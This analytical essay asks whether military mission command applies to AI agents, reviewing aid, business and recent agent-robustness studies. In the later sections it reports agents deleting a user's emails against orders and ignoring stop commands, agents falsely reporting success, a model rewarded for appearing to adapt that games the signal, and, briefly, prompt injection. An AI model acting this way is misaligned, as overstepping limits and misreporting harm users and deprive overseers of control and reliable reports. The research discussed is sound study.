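Doug Orsi and Bobby Mundell, two retired colonels, reviewed 52 research projects on mission command by students at the Army War College. They report in War Room, the college's online journal, soon after the 2019 manual came out, that the students named bureaucracy at home bases as one of the obstacles. Soldiers must complete a risk-planning worksheet before travelling for leisure, and officers who want to run a shooting range at their home station face many rules. When something goes wrong, the Army tends to write a checklist and require approval from more senior people in future.

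Distrust is part of the explanation. In focus groups, lieutenant colonels, colonels and senior sergeants doubted whether captains, majors and mid-ranking sergeants had the experience to run training at home. Some of those doubts may be justified, but officers who never get to make decisions at home will have had little practice when they must make them in battle.

Orsi and Mundell also suggest that delegating may be fairly easy in the field because commanders struggle to micromanage troops spread across kilometres of ground. If so, some delegation that looks like trust happens only because commanders are too far away to interfere. That fits what happened with the German radios and the American helicopters over Vietnam.

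New technology could have the same effect. Matei and Reed acknowledge that better sensors and AI analysis may tempt senior leaders to closely supervise every tactical decision. They report that an American targeting system has cut the time needed to process satellite images for strike recommendations from twelve hours to less than a minute. They propose sending plenty of data up the chain of command and only short, selected information down it. This might spare a captain from overload, but it would not stop a general from watching the captain. Someone also has to select what the captain sees, and if they select it according to the old plan, the captain at the bridge will never hear about the ford.

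Heath Major, a U.S. Army captain who wrote about the subject at the Marine Corps' staff college in 2013, expected the greatest difficulty at battalion level, because a battalion commander has far more experience than the captains below, while brigade and battalion commanders usually have similar amounts. When guidance is unclear, he writes, some subordinates take initiative that doesn't match what the commander wanted, and others take none because they fear punishment. Shattuck's experiment, which tested the same step in the chain of command, found both kinds of captain.

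More recent evidence comes from *FY 25 Mission Command Training Program* (Mower, Sabella and colleagues, 2026), which introduces trainers' observations from five large exercises held in the 2025 financial year. The programme trains the headquarters of corps, divisions and special operations forces, and it arranges most of its observations by warfighting function, such as intelligence or the movement of forces. These observations can help a headquarters improve, but they are less suited to showing whether captains depart from stale orders, or whether units do better when their captains do so.

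Most of this evidence is professional opinion, and officers who write about mission command may be unusually dissatisfied with it. But the complaints are consistent, and the Army's leaders share some of them. In the foreword to Finney and Klug's anthology, the general in charge of the Army's doctrine centre called mission command "less apparent" in garrison and training than in combat.

### Aid projects in predictable and unpredictable countries

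Foreign aid offers a better comparison, because many agencies run similar projects in the same countries and evaluators score them. In *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, Honig (2018) examined whether agencies that trusted their field staff coped better in unstable places, using results from more than 9,000 projects that nine agencies carried out in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013.

An aid agency's headquarters supervises from a distance, as the battalion commander does. Honig gives the hypothetical example of a project run with a country's youth ministry to teach young people skills. A year in, the minister falls out of favour, and a successor will probably neglect anything associated with the old minister. A well-informed field officer might see this coming and quietly bring more career civil servants onto the project's committee. The officer could not prove to headquarters that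 the minister was in trouble until it was too late. The plan to work through the minister was sound when the agency wrote it, so it is a stale instruction in the strict sense.

Honig scored each agency's autonomy from 0 to 1, using international surveys of how donors behaved. The score combines how secure an agency is from political pressure at home with how readily it gives up control. DFID, then Britain's aid agency, scored 0.80, and its American counterpart, USAID, scored 0.36. As a check, Honig asked aid experts to rate the agencies, and their ratings agreed fairly well with his scores (a correlation of 0.73). He used an index of state fragility to measure how unpredictable each country was.

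All the agencies did worse in more fragile countries, but the drop was much larger for those with little autonomy. Honig converted evaluators' project ratings to a six-point scale. The least autonomous agency's predicted rating was more than half a point lower in a country like Nigeria than in one like Armenia, compared with a difference of only about 0.06 points for the most autonomous agency.

Each agency's projects are compared only with its own projects elsewhere, so an agency that rates all its projects generously does not distort the result. More generous ratings in fragile countries would still distort it if they came from one of the more autonomous agencies. Honig therefore accounted for whether project staff, an internal evaluation unit or an outside contractor did the rating, and the pattern remained. He also found no sign that autonomous agencies chose countries or types of work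 where success was easier.

The main weakness is that the comparison covers only nine agencies. Those that gave their staff more freedom may also have hired better people or kept them in a country longer. The comparison also shows only how much each agency's results declined as conditions became less predictable, not which agency was better overall.

Honig's case studies show more clearly how control affected the work. In the mid-2000s both USAID and DFID tried to improve local government in South Africa. USAID began by sending trainers to hold sessions on set topics, and counted the sessions and the people who attended. A member of the team said that staff clearly sensed the training was failing but kept going because of the targets. DFID placed advisers in municipalities for two or three years and let them set the goals on which they reported. Its project was not a great success, but Honig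 judges it substantially more successful than USAID's.

The training targets were probably a poor instruction from the start, so this case is better evidence about incomplete instructions than about stale ones. It also shows that knowing the purpose isn't enough. USAID's staff knew the aim was better local government, but they lacked the authority to stop counting seats and do something else.

Honig did not measure how clearly any agency explained its aims to its staff, so the findings don't show whether a statement of purpose made autonomous field workers more effective.

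### Firms in the Great Recession

Economists have found a similar pattern in manufacturing. In a recession, conditions change quickly, so local managers' knowledge becomes more valuable to a company. But those managers may also resist closing projects or laying people off, which is a reason to take decisions away from them. During the slump of 1920–21, one senior manager at the chemical company DuPont called for a "dictator" with full authority to deal with the crisis, while another wanted to give each product division control of its own business. DuPont decentralised in September 1921, after months of argument.

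Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021), in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization and Growth in Bad Times*, tested which effect was stronger in the recession after the 2008 financial crisis. They used a 2006 survey in which interviewers asked plant managers at medium-sized manufacturers how much they could decide without headquarters about investment, hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. The managers did not know that their answers were being scored, and the interviewers did not know how well the firms were doing. Sales figures were available for 1,330 of these firms, in ten countries. A separate US Census Bureau survey provided data on 8,800 American plants.

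The researchers then compared industries whose exports fell during the crisis with those whose exports did not. In the industries that suffered, sales fell by 8.2% a year at decentralised firms and 11.8% a year at centralised ones. Over three years, that difference comes to roughly 8% of original sales. In the other industries, there was practically no difference. The American plants showed a similar pattern, with the advantage of decentralisation about 3.5 percentage points a year larger in the industries that suffered.

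The advantage was temporary. Decentralised and centralised firms had grown at similar rates before the crisis, but their growth rates began to diverge in 2008 and converged again after about five years. The researchers estimated that decentralised firms grew faster in industries where exports were growing by less than 8%. Two-thirds of the firms in the international sample were in such industries during the recession, compared with 12% beforehand. These results fit the threshold calculation better than a rule of always delegating as much as possible, since giving up central control is more useful when headquarters' plans are more likely to be out of date.

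Aghion and colleagues also looked for direct evidence that unpredictability was responsible. They gauged how turbulent an industry had become by how many products its American plants added or dropped. Decentralised plants did relatively better where this turnover had increased more. Once the researchers allowed for turnover, the link between decentralisation and the fall in exports shrank by about a quarter and was no longer statistically significant. Turbulence therefore seems to explain part, though perhaps not all, of the advantage.

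Firms choose how much to delegate, so those that delegated may have differed in other ways. The researchers allowed for many such differences, including firm size and the education of the workforce. They also compared plants within the same American company, and those with more authority still did better in the crisis. The American managers were describing in 2010 how much authority they had held in 2005, and may not have remembered accurately, but this is still much stronger evidence than a list of battles.

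A plant manager's position still differs from that of the captain at the bridge. The manager already has the right to introduce a new product without first deciding whether an order has gone stale, while the captain has an explicit order and must judge whether to break it. The survey's questions about authority also didn't cover whether headquarters had explained its aims, so managers with wide authority would have scored the same whether or not they knew what the company was trying to achieve.

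## How far is an AI agent like a subordinate out of contact?

The aid workers and plant managers who used their freedom well had learned how their organisation worked and could lose their jobs. Mission command requires at least as much of a captain, who should be competent, share experience and a professional language with the commander, report what happens and answer for the result. Like the captain, an AI agent works from instructions written earlier, but it meets some of these conditions only in a different form and others not at all.

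### How people brief agents now

People who delegate to both colleagues and agents already treat them differently. In the Google DeepMind study *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals at their own company to choose a project that would take a few months. Each then spent 20 minutes writing a specification for a human colleague and 20 minutes writing one for an AI. The researchers described the AI as competent, based on the best models of 2025, and able to run code, search the internet and write documents.

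The specifications for the AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for the colleague. The colleague got what the researchers call a compass: a goal, the reasons it mattered and some possible directions. The AI got "railway tracks", with all 16 participants prescribing its outputs in detail and half telling it which sources to use. Many also added rules about when to stop and check in. One told the AI to wait for approval of its search criteria before looking for any papers.

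The participants generally gave the AI the purpose too. One designer put everything from the colleague's version into the AI's, then added a long note with further instructions. They seem to have doubted that a purpose would be enough.

Participants expected an AI to follow instructions literally and miss their intent. One engineer feared that an AI told to "use a database" would pick a sophisticated system that was very hard to maintain, where a colleague would choose something simple. Others thought an AI would pick one approach and continue without asking questions. A researcher studying harms to disabled people chose the AI's background reading herself because she did not trust the information it already had on the subject. They also gave the AI more to read than they would give a colleague, because it can process thousands of files, whereas a colleague has limited time and might resent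 the request.

This is sound doctrine if the beliefs behind it are true, since the U.S. Army also tells commanders to delegate less to people whose skill they doubt. But nobody carried out any of the 32 specifications, so the study shows what the participants believed about AI, not which style works better. The participants were also experienced users at a single company, judging models that are now out of date.

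Petridis and colleagues suspect that railway tracks would be especially brittle if a project's requirements changed partway through. Some would probably last longer than others. A list of approved websites is out of date as soon as one closes, whereas an instruction to report every evening remains useful throughout the project.

### Competence and trust

AI agents are competent, but unevenly across tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete about half the time, based on how long a human expert would take. Nichols (2026) notes in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that this length has risen from four minutes in 2023 to more than 16 hours. Yet Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

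A commander who has watched a captain plan a difficult night march can assume that the captain can read a map. An AI agent's success at a hard task is weaker evidence that it can do an easy one. Nichols therefore wants commanders to judge agents by their records on particular tasks. Noticing that an order has gone stale is one such task, and researchers have tested it separately.

Trust is harder to transfer to machines. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) rates how far each principle of mission command applies to machines, and mutual trust is the only one rated a plain "No". A commander can become confident in how a machine behaves, but the machine does not come to trust the commander.

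It may not matter much if an agent lacks trust in its commander. Subordinates need that trust largely because taking the initiative exposes them to blame, and an agent has no career to protect. The lack of a common history is probably a bigger loss. One of the DeepMind participants, planning a house renovation, said of a human expert, "I hired them because they know where to go". An agent starts every job as a newcomer unless its software saves notes from earlier ones. But longer service together made no clear difference to Shattuck's captains, so it is uncertain how much a common history helps even among people.

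Developers can build confidence in an AI agent by running the same model through thousands of trial jobs before anyone relies on it, which no army can do with a captain. But the trials have to resemble the real job, and a new version of the model may behave differently from the one the developers tested.

### A common language

*AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command* (Freestone, 2026), a paper for the Australian Army, argues that ordinary language is the bottleneck. Words have several meanings, and speakers leave out whatever they expect the listener to know. Programming languages avoid both problems, because each symbol has one meaning and the programmer must spell out everything the machine needs. Armies partly solve these problems by using standard formats for orders and having people read messages back, and they rely on common training for the rest. For example, nobody has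 to tell a captain to avoid needless casualties.

Freestone points out that neither a person nor a machine can work out such unstated aims from the order alone. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a flight to Melbourne "next Wednesday, some time around 7". The agent has to decide which Wednesday the user means and how close to seven is close enough. It must then turn the request into code or mouse clicks, which can lose some of the user's intent. Freestone would let the army use agents for low-stakes work such as summarising and translating, but not for work that involves a high level of trust or independent decisions.

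Models already have more context than this argument implies. Developers train them on vast amounts of human writing, which contains plenty of evidence that commanders dislike casualties. Agents are more likely to lack local knowledge, such as what a user prefers or what the team agreed last month. Some agents can also work from written instructions to finish jobs that would take an expert two days. This suggests that ambiguity is a smaller barrier than Freestone thinks, although test instructions are probably clearer than most people's.

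Precise language would not prevent instructions from going stale either. "Hold the bridge" is clear, but a conventional computer program would keep holding it after the battalion had crossed upstream. Freestone's case is therefore stronger as a warning about incomplete instructions than as an argument against telling an agent the purpose of its instructions.

Freestone also raises a problem that captains rarely face. Ordinary software keeps instructions separate from data, but a language model receives both as text. An attacker can therefore hide a command in a web page or document that the agent will read, which is called prompt injection. An enemy may send a captain false orders by radio, but a captain is very unlikely to treat a command printed in a newspaper as an order.

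### Reporting and answering for the result

An agent can instantly report a departure from its orders, and its software can log every command it runs, which gives the user a fuller record than any captain could provide. The agent's own account may still be wrong. Users in *Babysitting AI Agents* describe agents that exceeded their authority or falsely claimed to have done something. In a follow-up study, the failures that 73 experienced users considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. A user who wants reliable reports has to ask for them in the brief and check them against the log.

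An agent also can't be answerable in the way a captain is. Nichols writes that a person becomes answerable when a commander orders them into a position, but an agent does not, so the commander must own every authority and every risk. Army commanders already remain responsible for what they delegate, but with an agent, no subordinate must answer too. A captain who leaves the bridge expects to explain the decision afterwards, which discourages reckless departures.

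Armies have also used the threat of censure to encourage initiative in hesitant officers. That threat is unlikely to work on an AI agent, whose readiness to act depends on its training and its brief. An agent may not need the encouragement anyway. The DeepMind participants thought current models already leaned towards action, and one assumed that an AI would "just steamroll right ahead". They wrote rules to make an AI stop.

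### How an agent can lose an order

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. Her instruction, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, was to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked in a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, and Yue says the agent lost the instruction at that point. It then started deleting emails and carried on even though she told it to stop three times over the next few minutes. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Yue had to run to the computer.

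Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails. The reports all rest on Yue's own posts, and she was not certain of the cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files but thought she might have missed something.

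Wang and colleagues recreated this case in the inbox experiment, and their results support her explanation. The restriction survived compaction in 25 of 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails without approval in 2 of those 25, compared with 28 of the 75 in which the summary had dropped the restriction. When the researchers repeated the restriction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the restriction therefore seems to explain most of the failures, but an agent can also disobey a restriction it still has.

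Summaries omit some kinds of instruction much more often than others. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions and found that the first summary after the users gave their instructions kept 81% of them. It lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without a prohibition, but it needs the prohibition to do the task correctly. An agent can also work out what it was building by rereading its files, but it can't recover a rule that existed only in the conversation once the summary has omitted it.

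Repeated compaction makes this worse, because each summary builds on the last. In a separate test, Salle and colleagues gave agents three rules against cheating on a programming task. On average, the summaries left out about one rule after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, even though the request for a summary explicitly asked for constraints. The models differed greatly, with GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries leaving out an average of 2.7 rules and Claude Opus 4.6's leaving out 0.5. Newer models may do better still.

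People forget orders too, but not usually in this pattern. A captain told not to fire before a signal will probably remember that order long after forgetting the bridge's map reference. Captains also often know when they have forgotten something and can ask a sergeant, whereas an agent may have no sign after compaction that anything is missing.

The agent can thus keep its goal but lose its limits. Mission command depends on subordinates having both, because the limits make it safe to let them pursue the goal in their own way. Neither study set out to test whether a statement of purpose survives compaction.

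Yue's experience also shows that a good record can be misleading. She trusted the agent after weeks of trials in an inbox too small to trigger compaction, so the trials never tested the step that later failed.

### An agent can usually call, but its copies may err together

The captain's radio is dead, but an agent can usually message its user easily. In the earlier calculation, asking was better unless the delay lost more than about half the operation's value. In most office work, waiting an hour or even overnight loses far less than that, so an agent will seldom have the captain's best reason for acting alone.

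The user may still be asleep or busy. One DeepMind participant compared briefing a long-running AI to steering a Mars rover, which commands take many minutes to reach. Questions also use up the user's attention, and the participants wanted control without having to manage the AI constantly. For military robots, the analogy with a captain out of contact can be exact, because an enemy may jam the link. Yue's messages, by contrast, could reach the agent, but they didn't stop it.

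Agents are also riskier than captains because ten copies of one model, given the same brief, are more likely to misread it in the same way. A battalion commander briefs several people with different backgrounds, so if one misreads the order, the others may well not.

Suppose each of ten captains has a 20% chance of misreading an order, and their mistakes are independent. On average two will misread it, and the chance that more than half do is below 1%. If ten copies of a model have the same 20% chance of misreading a brief but always read it the same way, the average is still two, but there is a 20% chance that all ten are wrong.

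Real copies fall somewhere in between. Wang and colleagues' agent always ran on the same model with the same restriction, but it deleted emails in only some sessions. None of the studies described here measured how often copies misread a brief in the same way.

Agreement between copies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between captains. The DeepMind participant who planned to have several pairs of agents compete on the same project, for example, might find that all the pairs start from the same mistake. But shared errors are easier to fix. A backbrief from one copy may reveal how the others will read the instructions, and rewriting one unclear sentence can correct every copy.

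### Should people command agents through intent?

Nichols thinks armed forces should stop treating AI agents as tools and command them as subordinates, with a clear intent and freedom over the method. Commanders would learn what an agent can do, translate their intent to suit it, and develop trust by observing how it performs when out of contact. Nichols's evidence is personal experience of running dozens of agents at home, which shows that agents can act on intent, but not that this works better than giving them detailed orders.

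Hepworth and colleagues also favour applying the doctrine to machines, though with more reservations. They want to replace "meaningful human control", in which a person oversees a machine directly and can step in, with "meaningful human command", in which the machine acts on its own within the commander's intent. They argue that constant supervision is impossible when the link fails, and that it removes the speed advantage of an autonomous machine.

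Yet Hepworth and colleagues' own ratings are lukewarm. They give competence and risk acceptance a "Yes", but shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative all get "Yes and No". Simple tasks translate easily into orders for a machine, while broad missions in confusing surroundings leave more room for misinterpretation. The ratings date from 2020, before today's agents, so they are more useful for choosing questions than for answering them. The "Yes" for risk acceptance is also doubtful. They give it because machines can quantify risk, but the U.S. Army asks commanders to accept the consequences of other people's mistakes, which is not a matter of calculation.

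The philosopher Jovana Davidovic sees danger in the abilities that would let an agent act on intent. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes a hypothetical commander who tells an agent that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks which one. The agent might choose which sensors to consult, decide which of several conflicting reports to believe, and return a probable answer. The commander still decides what to do, but the agent has already made many of the judgments that decision rests on. Davidovic concludes that armies cannot justifiably use such agents to combine data or manage battles where lives are at stake.

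Hepworth and colleagues answer a similar worry by arguing that a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of such a system, so someone is always responsible. That is true, but a commander can be responsible for a decision without having had a real chance to judge it. This objection has less force where people can check and undo the work. A software developer can read an agent's changes before accepting them, and reject them if the agent has misunderstood their purpose.

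## Do agents notice that a plan no longer fits?

Knowing the purpose of a job helps an agent only if it notices that its plan no longer serves that purpose. The captain at the river had to see the vehicles, work out what they meant and then change what the company was doing. A captain who knows the purpose can still fail at any of these steps. In 2026, several research groups tested how well AI agents carry them out, mostly by changing something in an agent's surroundings without telling it.

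### Breaking one assumption

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, ran the most detailed of these tests. They gave agents jobs to do in a computer terminal, such as repairing software or summarising log files. Their system, AGNI, takes a job that an agent has already completed, finds an assumption the agent relied on, and makes it false. The goal, the instruction and the test for success stay the same.

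Suppose an agent completed a job by saving a file in a particular folder. AGNI might make that folder read-only, which gives three versions of the job:

- In the *base* version, the agent can write to the folder and its usual approach works.
- In the *changed* version, the folder is read-only. The agent gets the same instruction as before and has to discover the problem itself.
- In the *disclosed* version, the folder is also read-only, and the instruction mentions this but gives no advice on what to do about it.

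Singh and colleagues kept a changed job only if the original solution failed, an adapted solution worked, and GPT-5.5 completed the job at least once in eight attempts, so every changed job was possible. They then gave seven models five attempts at each of 345 pairs of base and changed jobs, drawn from three task sets. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded on the base version and then on the changed one.

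| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
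| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

A model's performance on the ordinary tasks did not reliably predict how well it would do after the change. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 before the change and 13 points lower after it.

Like a mission order, these agents' instructions stated the result and mostly left the method to them. The required result never changed, but the agents often failed anyway. Singh and colleagues did not compare instructions with and without a wider reason for the task, so a reason might still have helped. But an agent that can't save a file has already been told that the user wants the file, and explaining why would probably add little.

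On Endless Terminals, telling the agents what had changed recovered 71.7% of the lost success on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. So the agents could usually deal with a problem they knew about. A user who learns that something has changed should probably tell the agent.

The size of the drop doesn't show how much ordinary changes hurt agents, because the researchers chose changes that would defeat the usual approach. They also made each change before the agent started work, so the agent's expectation of how computers are normally set up was out of date, but the user's instructions were not.

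Most of the changes resemble the blown-up bridge. A few resemble the harder case, in which the plan can still be carried out but no longer does any good. One job was to count the errors and warnings in some log files. The changed version stored the same text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search ran without failing but found nothing. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zeros as suspect, inspected the raw files and produced the right counts. In another, the stronger GPT-5.5 also treated the zeros as suspect, but it repeated the same kind of search and reported zeros.

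### Where the agents got stuck

Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the changed Endless Terminals runs. They counted an agent as recognising a change only if it treated the evidence as unexpected, since an agent can ignore an error message that appears on the screen.

| Share of runs reaching each stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something was wrong | 80.6% | 80.0% |
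| Diagnosed what had changed | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the approach successfully | 77.5% | 47.1% |

The two models recognised trouble equally often. Much of Grok-4.20's shortfall came from then failing to work out the cause, and in 40.7% of its runs it repeated an approach that had already failed, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 nearly always found a way round a problem once it had noticed it, so most of its failures came from runs in which it never noticed. If better models keep improving at diagnosis, noticing problems may be the main remaining difficulty.

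Agents did worse when they changed their approach without first diagnosing the problem. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 68% of these runs, compared with 96% when it had diagnosed the problem. Grok-4.20 succeeded in 20% and 64%, respectively. Some of the difference may arise because problems that are easy to diagnose are also easy to fix.

An agent can have a goal in writing and still fail to act on it, as one Terminal-Bench 2 job shows. The user wanted some lost edits restored to a website, including a biography that mentioned Stanford. The researchers had set up Git, which tracks versions of files, to reuse an old decision and keep the earlier biography. In two runs with the same instruction, Kimi-2.6 read the old text and recognised that Git had kept it. In one run, it saw that the Stanford update was missing and retrieved it. In the other, it accepted Git's report that the conflict was resolved,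 saved the old biography and declared the job done without comparing the result with what the user had asked for.

### What training changed

Ordinary training made agents better at their jobs but not much more adaptable. Singh and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding successful attempts. When all the training jobs were unmodified, its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on the base version of Endless Terminals, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on the changed version.

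Replacing half the training jobs with changed versions of the other half raised success on new changed jobs to 29.5% without hurting base performance. Success reached 37.9% when the model also had to label each action during training as, for example, inspecting, diagnosing or revising. The gains were much smaller on TB-Lite, where mixing in changed jobs raised success from 2.7% to 5.0%.

Rewarding the model for appearing to adapt worked badly. Under one scheme, it quickly followed 88.2% of failures with an action labelled as diagnosing or revising, up from 31.5%, but its success rate on changed jobs fell to 25.1%. The model had learned to produce these actions without really adapting. Practice with plans that really fail seems more useful, and Shattuck's exercise gives officers roughly this kind of practice.

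### Seeing something and using it

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how often agents act on what they see. They placed a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to find it, for instance as a file called "solution.sh" in its working folder. They then counted how often the solution appeared in the agent's context and how often the agent did anything with it, such as opening the file.

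On Terminal-Bench, the three models tested came across the solution in 79–81% of runs and used or examined it in 37–50%. On SWE-Bench, a set of real software faults, the models found the solution in 53–98% of runs and followed it up in 6–17%. The gap was widest on AppWorld, which covers everyday tasks involving email, notes and calendars. In 97.5% of runs there, GPT-OSS-120B saw a line of documentation for a command offering the complete solution, but it used the command in 0.5%.

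In some of these cases, the agent may have reasonably left a ready-made answer alone because using it looked like cheating, but that probably doesn't explain all of them. GPT-OSS-120B followed up the solution on Terminal-Bench in 11% of runs when it could reason only a little and in 37% when it could reason a lot. Giving agents a special file-editing tool made them less likely to look at solutions they had found, perhaps because they went straight to editing.

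The agents in this experiment met an opportunity that their instructions didn't cover, and they mostly didn't take it. Their instructions hadn't gone out of date, so the experiment is closest to the case in which a company takes its bridge early and sees an empty ridge beyond.

### When the old way still seems to work

A blocked plan produces an error message, but an agent's old method can still run after it has stopped doing what the user wants. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied this second problem, which is like that of a captain who keeps holding a bridge that is no longer useful.

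The experiment used a small calendar, a task list and a mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the agent had to enter meeting invitees under "attendees" in one calendar and under "guests" in the other. The agent first completed a job successfully on one version. It then received a similar job on either the same version or the other one, and nobody mentioned the switch. The service accepted an outdated entry as if it were correct, but ignored it. A comparison group did the second job without having done the first.

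In one set of trials, the documentation was incomplete. For example, it might define a task's priority as a number from 1 to 4 without specifying whether 1 or 4 was the most urgent. Agents with no experience succeeded in 63% of these jobs, mostly by making the usual assumption. Agents with valid experience succeeded every time, while those with out-of-date experience succeeded only 23% of the time.

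Better documentation was enough for agents without experience, but not for those with out-of-date experience. With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88–100% of jobs, depending on the kind of change, while those with out-of-date experience succeeded in 26–49%. Even when the tool's description called a field "guests", many of the experienced agents still used the old name, "attendees". This created a meeting with nobody invited, yet the agent told the user it had succeeded. Agents reported success in 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation.

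The experienced agents had mostly stopped checking the documentation. At most 6% searched it before acting, whether or not their experience was still valid. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash detected that a field had disappeared from the tool's description, but its reasoning included "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." Success after a change fell from 46% for agents with one earlier job to 26% for those with ten. Long service had failed to help Shattuck's captains, but experience harmed these agents because they had learned a method.

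Xu and colleagues tried several remedies on agents with out-of-date experience:

| What the researchers added | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| Instruction beside the request to read the documentation | 99% | 25% |
| Instruction to check the stored result and correct any mismatch | 91% | 69% |

Announcing that the service had been updated barely helped, raising success to 50% with complete documentation. Putting the instruction to read the documentation in the system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives at the start) lowered success to 29%. The agents followed that instruction during the earlier job but almost never during the later one.

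Checking the result was the only remedy that worked well in both settings. It more than doubled the number of model calls, but nobody had to know in advance what might change. It is also the remedy closest to commander's intent, since the agent compares its result with what the user wanted. The agent needs information about what the user wanted to make that comparison, and here the request provided it by naming the people to invite.

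The services were simple, and each changed in only one way. The results also depended on how the test supplied experience. When the researchers wrote the earlier job's history by hand and included a step to check the result, success after a change was 88%, because the agents copied the check along with everything else. Tests that use tidy, hand-written histories may therefore make agents look more alert than they are.

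### Facts that change after the agent has read them

An agent can also read a correct fact and act on it later, after it has stopped being true. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated office software. As with the calendar, the agent can still complete the task as planned, but doing so produces the wrong result.

In the first of two jobs, an agent used email, a calendar and a booking site to choose a suitable clinic appointment. After the agent had read where a session would take place, the location changed without notice. Claude Opus 5 attempted the same 16 bookings under three conditions. It succeeded in none when the confirmation page gave no extra information, in 2 when the page carried a reminder to check and a link to the original record, and in 15 when the page showed the current location. It followed the link in only one of the 16 runs with the reminder.

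A human assistant who had read the location a few minutes earlier might not have checked again either. Without new information, the agent was like the captain in thick fog. Showing it the location also saved it from using actions to go back and look, which matters because each run was limited to 48 actions.

The other job was to approve insurance payments. The correct payment was the amount claimed minus the deductible (the part the customer pays), up to the policy's current limit. Suppose a customer claims $900 with a deductible of $100, and the limit drops from $1,000 to $600 while the agent is working. The correct payment then drops from $800 to $600.

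| Model | Correct payments, no extra information | Correct payments, current policy shown again |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Opus 5 looked the policy up again in all ten runs without extra information, although it had hardly ever rechecked the clinic's location. The wording may explain the difference, because the insurance instruction referred to the policy in force at the time of approval and the clinic instruction had no equivalent. A brief that ties a task to current conditions gives the agent a reason to look again. But Sonnet 5 rechecked in only one run of ten with the same insurance instruction. The jobs also differed in other ways, and Kadu and colleagues did not test the wording separately.

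These numbers are rough because there were so few attempts. The improvement from showing Opus 5 the clinic's location was still significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Sonnet 5's improvement was significant only before that correction, and the Gemini model's was not significant even then.

### Memories that are no longer true

Assistants that remember their users face a slower version of this problem. In an example from Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, a user says that they cycle to work every day and months later mentions having broken a leg. The user never says that the cycling has stopped, but the assistant should work it out. The benchmark contains 400 such scenarios, buried in up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation, and asks three kinds of question about each:

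- A direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work.
- A misleading request takes the old fact for granted, such as asking for a maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
- A neutral request, such as asking for a commuting plan for the week, mentions neither the cycling nor the leg.

In half the scenarios, the new information concerns the same fact as the old. In the other half, as with the leg, it concerns something else and undermines the old fact indirectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the models tested, at 55.2% overall. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%.

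| Gemini 3.1 Pro's score | Same fact | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 92% | 69% |
| Misleading request | 30% | 14% |
| Neutral request | 71% | 55% |

The model usually answered correctly when asked whether the old fact was out of date. It often failed to apply that knowledge when planning, and mostly failed to when the request assumed the old fact was still true. Those requests matter most here because, like stale instructions, they rest on an outdated assumption. An agent might keep holding the bridge as ordered, even if it could correctly answer that the battalion no longer needed it.

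Some of the marking seems strict. Someone with a broken leg might still want a bicycle maintained. In another scenario, a user finds a desert scorpion in their boot, and the assistant is meant to conclude that they have moved away from Portland, though they might have been on holiday. Such cases could lower the scores, but probably not enough to explain a fall from 92% to 30%.

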